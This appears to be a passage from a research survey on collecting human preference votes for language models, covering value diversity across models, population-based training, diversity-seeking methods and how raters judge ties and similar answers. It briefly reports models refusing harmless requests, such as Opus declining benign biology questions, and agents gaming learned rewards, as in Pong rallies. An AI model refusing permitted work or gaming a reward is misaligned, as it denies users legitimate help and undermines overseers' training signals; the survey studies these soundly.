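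They then collected human votes on answers of this kind. The dataset they released, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people voted on each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where voters split. Voters also explained their choices for 44% of the comparisons. Llama 3.3 70B wrote every candidate answer. At the start of each conversation, three of the four answers came from the diverse-values instruction and one was ordinary.

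*PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset on values around the world, uses Community Alignment as a baseline instead of PRISM and cites the PRISM experiment as one reason. A later section compares what voters could express in the two datasets.

### Whether an instruction makes a different agent

Llama wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, so every pair comes from a single model. Yet two of these answers may differ more in the values they express than answers from two rival companies' models. One might conclude that the instruction turned Llama into several agents, and that the method's success therefore shows the value of comparing different agents.

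Whether this is right depends on the kind of instruction. If a developer tells Llama to answer every message as a devout person would, it becomes a different agent, because it will mention faith in reply after reply. Models can follow such instructions fairly well. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave four models questions with four possible actions, each representing a different value. The models were right 88.7% of the time when asked which action fitted a named value. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who holds that value. Gemini's performance dropped the most, by 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement.

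Negatively correlated sampling doesn't produce lasting agents of this kind. Llama writes four answers to each prompt at once, and nothing connects the second answer to one prompt with the second answer to the next, so the differences between answers don't reflect stable tendencies. One answer to the procrastinating user recommends getting on with the task, and another recommends enjoying the break. On another prompt, the answers may differ over money or family.

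Because the contrasts change from prompt to prompt, value and style are less likely to vary together in every pair, as they can with two fixed agents. But the researcher has to label the answers to find out which values each pair contrasts. One model also has to write answers for every point of view, and what it writes for a devout person may not be what a devout person would like to hear. Adding models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) warns that using several models to simulate a population does not give several populations.

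### Similar ideas in different words

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers in general, without singling out values. It collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, then used software to measure how close the answers were in meaning, where 1 is the closest possible. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For answers from the same model, the average was above 0.8 79% of the time. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, including "with bold, eye-catching".

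These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request normally are. Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of the original answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The typical similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, so a score of 0.75 between two models is weak evidence that their answers express the same idea.

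Some of the effect remained after this check, as Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But they point out that people have made this comparison since antiquity, and that nobody had measured how varied human answers would be.

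*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared answers from 23 models with answers from about three people per prompt. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in almost all languages and model families. The eight exceptions all involved one of two very small models, whose answers outside English became incoherent. Three people per prompt can't show the full range of human answers, but the result suggests that the models' answers aren't alike only because they respond to the same question. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) found a similar pattern in specialised work, with research hypotheses from 12 different models nearly as alike as repeated hypotheses from one model.

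For anyone collecting votes, the most useful measurements are in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which scores meaning and wording separately. The score approaches 1 when answers from different models are about as similar as answers from the same model. It was 0.905 for overall meaning, but only 0.341 and 0.505 on two measures of shared wording, and 0.364 for the use of bold and similar emphasis. So if the answers come from two models instead of one, voters will see noticeably different styles but much the same content. They may find the answers easier to tell apart, but they will then likely be choosing between styles.

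Instructions can also change style more than content. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery. By one measure, the variety of answers rose by 66% within each model and by 175% across all the models' answers combined, while the distance between the models' average answers grew by only 26%. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. A developer who asks for diverse answers therefore needs to check what varies, as Zhang and colleagues did with their value scales.

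### Dilemmas on which models agree

Everyday requests may be a poor test, because describing a phone case doesn't require choosing between values. Huang, Qin and colleagues instead turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into multiple-choice questions. They counted how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose actions representing each of ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. The correlation between any two models' totals was at least 0.99, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

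Noise partly explains this contrast too. Each of the 47 people answered just over a hundred questions, while most of the models answered 15,000, each several times. When a question was repeated, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time. Two models with identical totals could still disagree about particular dilemmas. The average human profile and the average model profile had a correlation of 0.99, which suggests the models resemble an average person but lack the variety of actual people.

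*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares groups instead of individuals, which largely avoids this problem. It covers ten conflicts between values, with answers from 23 leading models and more than 1,200 people for each conflict, after excluding answers that changed with the order of the options. Human majorities ranged from 52% to 74%. On seven conflicts, a much larger share of the models' answers, 87% to 99%, agreed with the human majority. On the other three, most of the models' answers went against the human majority. In one of these, models favoured equity over honesty, while a slight majority of people preferred honesty.

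These shares give a rough idea of how often answers from two different models would favour opposite sides. If 93% of model answers favour one side, two answers drawn at random will be on opposite sides 13% of the time. Two randomly chosen people will disagree 47% of the time if 63% of people favour one side. Voters comparing two model answers would therefore usually see the same value favoured in both, even on a prompt that divides people almost evenly.

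Other studies also found signs of agreement. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that leading models gave the same ethical verdict about 91% of the time on average. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) measured how ten models' priorities changed between an abstract questionnaire and concrete dilemmas. On average, 7.8 of the ten moved in the same direction on any given value, only somewhat more than the 6.2 or so expected if each model's direction were decided by a coin toss.

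Including weaker models adds some variety, but that variety may not be useful. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that large commercial models have similar and stable value profiles, while those of smaller and less mature models are scattered. It attributes the scatter to limited ability and shallower training rather than real differences in outlook.

### Prompts chosen for disagreement

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, in which Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for disagreement between models to find gaps in the written rules that companies use to train them. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind Community Alignment.) They started with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write a request that brought each pair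 into conflict. They then wrote further versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the company's board that moving to the cloud will halve costs, with no caveats.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a seven-point scoring guide, from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and used it to score all twelve answers. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger one to measure disagreement. They kept requests where it was at least 1.5, which guarantees that at least two models scored three or more points apart.

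Of about 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced a significant disagreement between at least one pair of models. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so this threshold is easy to meet. More than 70,000 requests, or just under a quarter, divided most of the models. The values expressed also varied by company. Across thousands of requests with high disagreement, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth.

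Models disagreed much more here than on the Reddit dilemmas, where they agreed almost perfectly, partly because the researchers searched a very large number of requests for ones that divide models. The form of the answers also matters. The Reddit study made every model choose one of four actions and compared only the totals. In the stress test, the models wrote freely to users who were often pushing for something questionable, so a model could also refuse, object or offer something else. Much of the disagreement is about whether to do what the user asks.

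In one example close to the grieving user's case, someone asked on their dead father's birthday for a letter in his voice, with his nickname for them and memories of fishing trips. Three Claude models sympathised but declined to write as the father, while most of the other models treated the request as harmless. If people voted between a refusal and a letter, researchers could learn something important about what mourners want from a chatbot, but not whether they want religious comfort.

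Newer models also differ in how they handle conflicts of values. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 100 requests that involved such a conflict, while Claude Opus 4.7 fully answered only 35 and replied to 60 with a clarifying question. Llama 3.3 70B asked a question in 42 cases and the other three models in at most 5. If a voter sees an answer from Gemini and a question from Opus, the vote will mostly show whether that person minds being asked. That preference is worth knowing about, but someone could easily mistake it for a preference about the values in conflict.

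Prompts like these partly restore the case for cross-model pairs. A developer could put such requests to a pool of models, score the answers, and pay for votes only where two models take opposite sides. A company could get contrasting answers from its own recent models and so stay close to on-policy data. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had 9,245 requests on which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet strongly disagreed, and 26,295 that divided OpenAI's five models. Some of these contrasts would be of little use, though. For instance, Opus often refused harmless biology questions because of a safety filter.

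The stress test used no human voters, so nobody has yet shown that votes on these pairs reveal more about people. The requests are also unusual by design, and a preference about promising the board huge savings may not carry over to ordinary conversations. Above all, choosing prompts on which models disagree only helps with values that at least one of the models expresses. If none of them offers a grieving user religious comfort without being asked, a developer who wants votes on such a response has to instruct a model to write it or train one to do so by default.

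## Training groups of agents to behave differently

A developer who wants to compare behaviours that existing models rarely show can train new agents to show them. Training changes an agent's weights, so the agent keeps the new tendency without needing an instruction in every prompt. Researchers call a group of agents trained side by side a population. Most work on populations has involved games and simulated robots, and researchers have only recently extended it to language models.

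### Population-based training

The best-known method, population-based training (PBT), comes from Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. Its purpose is to find good training settings, such as the learning rate, while training is still going on. For agents that play games it works like this:

1. Between 10 and 80 learners start with different random weights and settings, and train in parallel.
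2. Every so often, each learner gets a score, such as its average over the last ten games.
3. Each learner in the bottom 20% gives up its weights and settings and copies those of a random learner from the top 20%.
4. The copy multiplies each setting by either 0.8 or 1.2, at random, and goes back to training.

On 15 levels of a 3D game, PBT raised the best agent's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance. But it also makes the population closely related, because copying can only reduce the number of lines of descent. In both experiments for which Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees, every final agent descended from the same initial one, though some rival lines survived for a long time.

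Suppose a company used PBT on chatbots and scored them with a reward model that slightly favoured secular answers. A learner that often mentioned faith would tend to score a little lower, and would probably eventually copy one that gave more secular answers. Changing its settings wouldn't bring the habit back, because the settings affect how a learner trains but don't change its goal.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues applied a version of PBT to eight copies of a small language model learning to solve puzzles (*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, 2026). With well-tuned settings, the best of eight separate runs reached 78.0% accuracy and the worst 73.0%. With PBT, the best reached 78.1% and the worst 77.0%, so almost all of the gain was among the weaker learners. The learners probably also write alike because they share weights, though similar accuracy alone doesn't prove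 it. Xu and colleagues warn that replacing weights too often reduces diversity, and their version replaces a learner's weights only when that learner falls well behind the best.

### Keeping agents apart

Agents that don't copy each other can still end up alike if they all train for the same reward. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained groups of five adapters to solve maths problems. Each adapter is a small set of extra weights for a language model that the whole group shares. In one kind of group, the adapters differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, and they wrote in nearly the same style. Their effective number of distinct behaviours, which can range from 1 to 5, was 1.04 with one base model and 1.03 with another.

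Hedayatian and colleagues' own method, RePPO, rewards each agent for differing from the others as well as for solving the problem. The developer first chooses some features that describe behaviour. The method then builds on an objective that adds up the agents' quality and subtracts a penalty for every pair that behaves alike:

penalty for agents i and j = √(qᵢ × qⱼ) × e^(−d² / ℓ²)

Here q is an agent's quality, d is the distance between the two agents' behaviour, and ℓ sets how quickly the penalty fades. If two agents each have a quality of 1 and behave identically, the penalty is 1, so together they are worth no more than one of them alone. At a distance of 2ℓ the penalty is only about 0.02. Following the objective exactly sometimes means making an agent worse to make it different, which made training very unstable. RePPO therefore always gives the task reward its full weight.

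The number of distinct behaviours rose to 1.85 with the first base model and 2.57 with the second, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. A simple classifier matched more than 80% of solutions to the correct one of the five adapters, compared with 41% and 53% when the adapters differed only in seed. Instructing the base model to write in five different styles had little effect on the number of distinct behaviours and lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points.

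So a population of language models can acquire stable, recognisable tendencies. But the chosen features were the amount of Python code, explicit checking, mathematical notation and markdown formatting, and Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge that the agents differed mostly in presentation. To learn about religion from votes between such agents, a developer would have to include a feature that measures religious content.

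A developer can also give each agent a different reward. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) did this with three simulated drivers. All three earned reward for avoiding collisions. One also earned it for driving fast with a clear lane ahead, another for keeping away from the nearest cars, and the third for driving fast in the right-hand lane. Because these agents have different goals, further training won't make them converge.

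Some groups of agents can be made to behave differently without training. *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2025) gives each language-model agent a few examples of how people responded to tasks, then selects a set of agents that together represent a given human population. The selection method uses submodular optimisation, which suits problems where adding an item helps less if the set already contains something similar.

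### Cooking with people

An agent's habits also depend on its training partners. Researchers often study this in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soup. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained without human data played very well with copies of themselves but drastically worse with a simulated human. Agents that train together can develop routines that fail when a person acts differently from their training partners.

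Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to avoid this with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents separately, each playing with copies of itself and starting from a different random seed. Separate training lets agents adopt different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. The researchers saved a copy of each agent when it was untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to work well with all of these saved copies, which were frozen so that only the new agent could adapt.

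In games with a simulated human, teams that included the new agent delivered 10.6 soups on average. When the researchers left earlier checkpoints out of the pool of training partners, the average fell to 4.7. Adding partners with different network designs to the full pool did not improve results. Much of the benefit therefore came from practising with partners of different skill.

Strouse and colleagues also had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways. After every two games, participants said which of the last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to every alternative. They also preferred an agent trained with a model of human play to one from a population whose members had trained together. Teams with these two agents delivered similar numbers of soups, so game scores alone would not have shown this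 preference. Because participants played a full game with each agent, they could respond to its habits as well as to individual moves.

Participants judged the agent that had learned from the training pool of 32 partners. They didn't compare the partners themselves, so the study is only indirect evidence about votes on a varied population of agents.

A pool of agents can vary in skill and convention and still lack variety in taste. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Every fully trained agent in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learns to cook onion soup, since they all train for the same score. A person who dislikes onions may collect only tomatoes, and an agent trained with this pool spoils the person's soup because it has never practised with such a partner. The paper's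 remedy is to include partners who like tomatoes, which PBT would tend to overwrite because they score lower.

Another approach is to reward differences in convention directly. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, which trains agents to play well with copies of themselves and badly with one another, with a safeguard against deliberately sabotaging the game. In a study with human players, it was the only method to exceed the average score people reached with an expert human partner. The researchers also found that people follow several conventions. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) instead trains a generative model on simulated partners and adjusts it with a small amount of human play, so that some of the variety comes from people.

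### Letting people define what counts as different

RePPO requires a developer to list the features on which agents should differ, and the developer may pick the wrong ones. The same problem affects quality-diversity methods, which look for a collection of good solutions that differ in specified ways. A common version divides the range of possible behaviour into cells and keeps the best solution found in each. If tomato cooks had their own cell, higher-scoring onion cooks couldn't replace them.

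Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the features from judgments of similarity. A person sees three solutions and answers whether the second or the third is more like the first. If the answer is the second, training adjusts the features to reduce

max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3))

where D is the distance between two solutions and m is a margin. The result is zero once the third solution is farther from the first than the second is, by at least m. Early solutions are often poor, so the method asks for new judgments as the search finds better ones.

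The experiments used little direct human feedback. In a robot-arm task and a maze task, the researchers simulated the judgments from the true positions of the arm and the robot. In a third task, generating varied images, a model trained on human ratings of image similarity supplied the judgments. In the arm task, the search reached 77% of the possible cells, compared with 80% when it had the true features and 63% for the best method without feedback.

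People later evaluated the images in a blind study on prompts that named a single subject. They preferred the varied sets 58.4% of the time and the ordinary sets 31.9% of the time, and were otherwise undecided. Because they chose between whole sets, their answers show that they liked variety but not which images they liked. The study also compared images rather than agents with lasting tendencies.

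*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a similar method and tests it on a standard suite of simulated tasks. For chatbots, a developer could show raters three replies to the grieving user and ask which of the first two was more like the third. If raters judged religious replies to be similar regardless of length, religion could become one of the features on which agents are trained to differ. Hedayatian and colleagues suggest learning features from preferences as a next step for RePPO.

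### Choosing which behaviour to show

Agents produce far more behaviour than people have time to compare. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. Both clips in a pair came from the agent in training. To decide which pairs to show, the researchers trained several reward models, usually three, each on a different random sample of the existing choices. They then generated about ten times as many pairs as they needed and picked those on which the models' predictions varied most.

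Using several reward models helps distinguish a near-tie in people's preferences from a lack of evidence. If three models all give each clip a 50% chance of winning, people may be indifferent between the two clips, and another vote may add little information. Predictions of 10%, 50% and 90% for one clip have the same average, but the disagreement shows that the existing votes aren't enough to tell which clip people prefer. Models trained on similar votes can still all be wrong in the same way.

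Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation. In tests with simulated votes, it did worse than random selection on some tasks. Collecting votes throughout training had a clearer benefit. When all the votes came from the beginning, a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. The full method also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which no ready-made reward existed, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

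A developer with two agents can look for situations where they act differently. Amitai and Amir's method runs the first agent and checks at every step what the second would have done. When the two choose different actions, the method lets the second agent continue alone for a few steps, records where it ends up, and brings it back to follow the first. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed. A viewer sees the five most important disagreements, with both agents shown together on screen.

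The ranking of disagreements affects what viewers can learn. Each agent estimates how good any situation is, and Amitai and Amir convert these estimates to a scale from 0 to 1. They add the two agents' estimates for each outcome and rank the disagreement by the gap between the totals. If both agents value one outcome at 0.9 and the other at 0.3, the totals are 1.8 and 0.6, and the disagreement ranks high. If each agent instead values the outcome of its own action at 0.9 and the other agent's at 0.3, both totals are 1.2 and the gap is zero, so the disagreement ranks at the bottom. The rule therefore favours moments when both agents rate one action as much worse than the other, and it can miss moments when the agents want different things.

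The results of the user studies fit this account. In the first study, 74 people watched pairs of agents play Frogger and chose the more skilled one. Those who saw the disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs than those who saw each agent's most important moments separately. In the second, 45 people watched the simulated drivers and judged which agent showed more of a given trait. Those who saw the disagreements did significantly better in only one comparison. Amitai and Amir attribute most of that advantage to chance, because the alternative video showed the distance-keeping driver only in the bottom lane. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the ranking rule may not be the only reason for the weaker result.

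Neither study asked people which agent they would rather have. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses similar data on where agents disagree to compare what they prefer, including the outcomes they reach after they diverge. A rule for choosing chatbot answers could likewise keep the two agents' estimates separate instead of adding them.

### Learning from better and worse behaviour

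A reward model can learn from agents that differ only in skill. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced a method called T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. For each Atari game, they recorded 12 playthroughs by checkpoints of a single learner and ranked them from worst to best. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to train a reward model to give a higher total reward to the better playthrough in each pair, then trained a new agent on that reward. If the reward model learns what changes as play improves, it may also recognise play better than any it has seen.

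The new agent beat the best recording in seven of the eight Atari games. In Breakout, it scored 221 points, against 32 for the best recording. The reward model could learn the wrong pattern, as in Pong, where it came to give higher rewards to long games without a clear winner.

Those rankings came from the true scores. Brown and colleagues also asked online workers which of two recordings showed better play, and used the most common of six answers for each pair. These labels agreed with the true scores 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best recording in five of the eight games, so it can tolerate considerable error in human labels.

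A related method, D-REX, needs no human rankings. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) explains that D-REX trains an agent to imitate a demonstrator, adds random noise to the agent's actions, and ranks the noisier behaviour as worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that more noise may not always mean worse performance in complex domains.

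Neither method is well suited to discovering an unfamiliar value. Adding noise to a chatbot that gives secular replies would produce garbled secular replies, and ranking them would train a reward model to score fluency. Checkpoints of one learner are similarly limited because they differ mostly in how far they have progressed towards the same goal. A later section covers training language models on gaps in quality.

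### Choosing between trade-offs

To learn what people value, a developer needs agents that are each better in some ways and worse in others. Amitai and Amir mention self-driving cars, where some buyers would put safety far ahead of everything else and others would accept a little more risk to arrive sooner. A developer can train a set of agents on different mixtures of two rewards and let each user choose an agent.

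Suppose four chatbots reply to grieving users, and each has average scores out of 10 for comfort and practical advice. A user weights comfort by w and practical advice by 1 − w, and chooses the chatbot with the highest weighted total.

| Agent | Comfort | Practical advice | Best choice if w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | above 0.8 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| D | 2 | 10 | below 0.2 |

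A user who prefers B to A gives up 1 point of comfort for 4 points of advice. This is worthwhile only if 4(1 − w) exceeds w, so w must be below 0.8. If the user also prefers B to C, w must be above 0.5. To narrow the range, the developer could train a fifth agent that scores 8 for comfort and 7.5 for advice. If the user still prefers B, w must be above 0.6.

Suppose instead that the alternative to B is a weak agent that scores 5 on both. B is better for every possible w, so a user who chooses without error always picks B, and we learn nothing about w from the choice. The agents differ in both comparisons, but only the first choice depends on the user's values, because in the second B is simply the more skilled agent.

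Real users make mistakes, so each choice makes some weights more likely without ruling the others out. Users also need to see enough replies to judge an agent's habits, and their tastes may not fit a weighted sum. Averaging over users can also mislead. If half of them have a w of 0.9 and half have a w of 0.1, the average is 0.5, for which the fifth agent is the best choice, even though the first group would choose A and the second D.

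None of the studies described here compares human votes on a trained population with votes on a single policy under equal conditions. A fair test would use the same prompts, similar raters and the same number of votes for both. It would then check which votes better predicted people's choices between new answers that neither source had written. The two sources' answers would also need to be equally good overall. Otherwise, a population might appear to reveal more about people only because some of its members were worse. Matching quality is hard because agents trained towards different goals rarely end up equally skilled.

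## How people judge similar and dissimilar answers

One argument for pairing answers from different agents is that a strong contrast makes the choice clearer for the person judging them. But researchers measure clarity in several ways, and a pair can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### Agreement, consistency, strength and ties

Agreement between raters is how often two people who see the same pair choose the same answer. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers often correct for chance with a number called Cohen's kappa:

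kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 75% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.5. When raters also grade their choices, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Consistency is how often a rater makes the same choice when shown the same pair of answers again. A devout rater who always picks the religious answer is perfectly consistent but may disagree with half of the other raters. Strength of preference is how much better the rater says the chosen answer is. A rater can strongly prefer one answer today and choose the other next week. A tie means the rater judged neither answer better. Ties are harder to interpret, because the rater may think both answers are good, think both are bad, or see no difference worth mentioning.

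Ties can greatly change how often raters appear to agree. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared AI-generated research ideas. Two raters gave the same verdict 44% of the time, but they took opposite sides only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one rater had a preference and the other called a tie.

Less evidence is available on how consistent people's judgments are. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons this gap could easily be due to chance. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases from PRISM in which a person gave the identical answer two scores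 that differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers searched for such cases, so we can't infer from the list how common they are.

People's general views seem steadier than their votes. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 PRISM participants reread a description they had written about 22 months earlier of how an AI should behave, and 92% said it still represented their preferences, although agreeing with one's own words is easier than producing them again. So a person may have stable preferences and still vote erratically on particular pairs.

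### Nearly identical answers

*Llama 2* reports the accuracy of Meta's reward models on test pairs, grouped by how strongly the rater preferred the chosen answer. The helpfulness model picked the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when the rater had called it "significantly better". Accuracy fell to 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better" or unsure. On safety pairs, the safety model's accuracy fell from 94.3% for "significantly better" to 55.3% for "negligibly better" or unsure. The paper also reports that raters agreed with each other more when the answers were more distinct.

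This is weaker evidence for contrast than it looks. The engineers treat pairs with strong preferences as pairs with distinct answers, but they grouped the pairs by how strongly the rater preferred one answer, not by how much the texts differed. Two very different replies that a rater likes equally would land in the bottom group along with the near-copies. The figures therefore show that strong preferences are easier to predict, but not that different answers cause them.

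In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tried to learn more from closely matched answers by removing the tie option. Raters had to call one answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, unless both were too bad to compare. When both answers had earlier received the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so a forced choice can reveal differences that a five-point score misses. But raters with no preference must invent one, and nobody can tell from the data which preferences were invented.

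The strength of people's preferences can also help in training. Wang and colleagues counted a "much better" vote three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one, which raised a reward model's benchmark score from 91.5 to 92.7. Requiring a larger gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers when the preference was stronger, as Meta had done, left the benchmark score at 91.5.

PRISM includes both kinds of pair, judged by the same people. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) estimated how strongly different features of an answer were associated with high ratings when the answers came from different models. They then used these estimates to predict which of two answers from the same model people would choose, and were right for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. What people reward in answers from different models evidently carries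 over only a little to choices between similar answers, at least for the features the study measured.

Dissimilar answers can also be hard to choose between. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompts that have several good answers from pairs whose answers paraphrase each other. Asked for the best season, a model might offer "fall" and "summer", which people can reasonably disagree about, or "fall" and "autumn", which mean the same thing. Three annotators estimated how ten people would split on each of 150 pairs, and the researchers compared these estimates with a reward model's predictions.

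Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that reward models track preferences poorly both when a prompt has several good answers and when the two answers are paraphrases, but their results support only the first claim. The correlation was 0.57 for prompts with several good answers, against 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer. For paraphrases it was 0.63, almost the same as the 0.64 for distinguishable answers, and the average error was smaller. Both results are tentative, because only 26 pairs were paraphrases and the "preferences" were guesses about other people. Still, they suggest that the reward model did worse on differences of taste than on near-copies.

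Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between two versions of one model, against 35% between unrelated models. But when voters did choose between two versions, the better one won more often than expected from the Bradley-Terry scores. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of votes that weren't ties, compared with the 60.3% expected from their results against other models.

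The researchers describe this with a multiplier k on the score gap:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s(A) − s(B))))

With k set to 1 for unrelated models, it is 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes and 1.12 for other models from the same company. One explanation is that each answer's appeal includes random noise, and similar answers share much of it. If the noise in two answers has correlation ρ, the shared part cancels and k equals 1/√(1 − ρ), so a k of 1.37 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.47. Bakshi and colleagues compare judging similar answers to choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener can concentrate on the few differences between the recordings, whereas choosing between one of them and something quite different is a matter of taste.

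So near-copies can produce a clear winner, but they still aren't a rich source of evidence about values. A k of 1.37 less than doubles the information in a vote, while the cross-model pair in the earlier worked example carried about 45 times as much information as the single-model pair. The result also concerns whole models, averaged over many prompts. For two answers sampled from one model, the researchers found a similar effect in an older set of votes on summaries (k was 1.17), but it disappeared in part of the data.

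Near-copies can also distort a choice among more than two answers. In an experiment with four AI judges, Bakshi and colleagues started with answers A and B and an unrelated third answer, then replaced the third with a near-copy of A. This raised the odds of the judges choosing B over A by about 10%, because A and its near-copy split the votes. The researchers found a clear effect among people for only one pair of models. If the effect holds more widely, offering people one religious and three similar secular replies to a grieving user would make the religious reply look slightly more popular than it is.

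Different models can also produce nearly identical answers. *Compare without Despair* (2024) measures how easily two models' outputs can be told apart, which it calls separability.

### What arena ties mean

Arena's scoring treats a tie as a sign that two models are equally good, so it moves their scores closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) that this is mostly wrong. Ties made up 30% to 40% of the votes in their three arena datasets. When they stopped updating the scores after ties, their predictions of later votes, including ties, improved by 1% to 3% on average.

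Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts, 35% more likely on the most objective ones, and somewhat less likely on the most subjective ones. How close the two models were in the rankings made almost no difference to the likelihood of a tie.

This fits with the higher rate of ties between related models. Bakshi and colleagues found that most of this excess remained among pairs with similar score gaps, and that models with more similar wording tied more often. Voters seem to call a tie when the two answers are alike or both adequate, so we can't infer much from a tie about the models' overall quality. Ties on arithmetic questions matter little to someone studying values, but a tie on the grieving user's message would be more interesting, particularly if the voter had seen both a religious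 and a secular reply and was happy with either. However, Arena would record the same tie for a voter who had skimmed two nearly identical replies.

### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters favoured opposite answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Agreement beyond chance, measured by weighted kappa, was low, at 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. A developer could reasonably average away such disagreement if it were mostly carelessness.

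The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and noted the likely causes, of which one pair could have several.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Someone who asks whether gold or silver makes the better gift may want a 53-word answer or a 356-word one. Someone who tells a model to pretend to be a database server may want it to play the part right away or to introduce itself first. Raters can disagree about these answers without either being wrong. Raters also disagreed about refusals, mainly in MultiPref, where they differed on whether a refusal was right and on which of two refusals was better.

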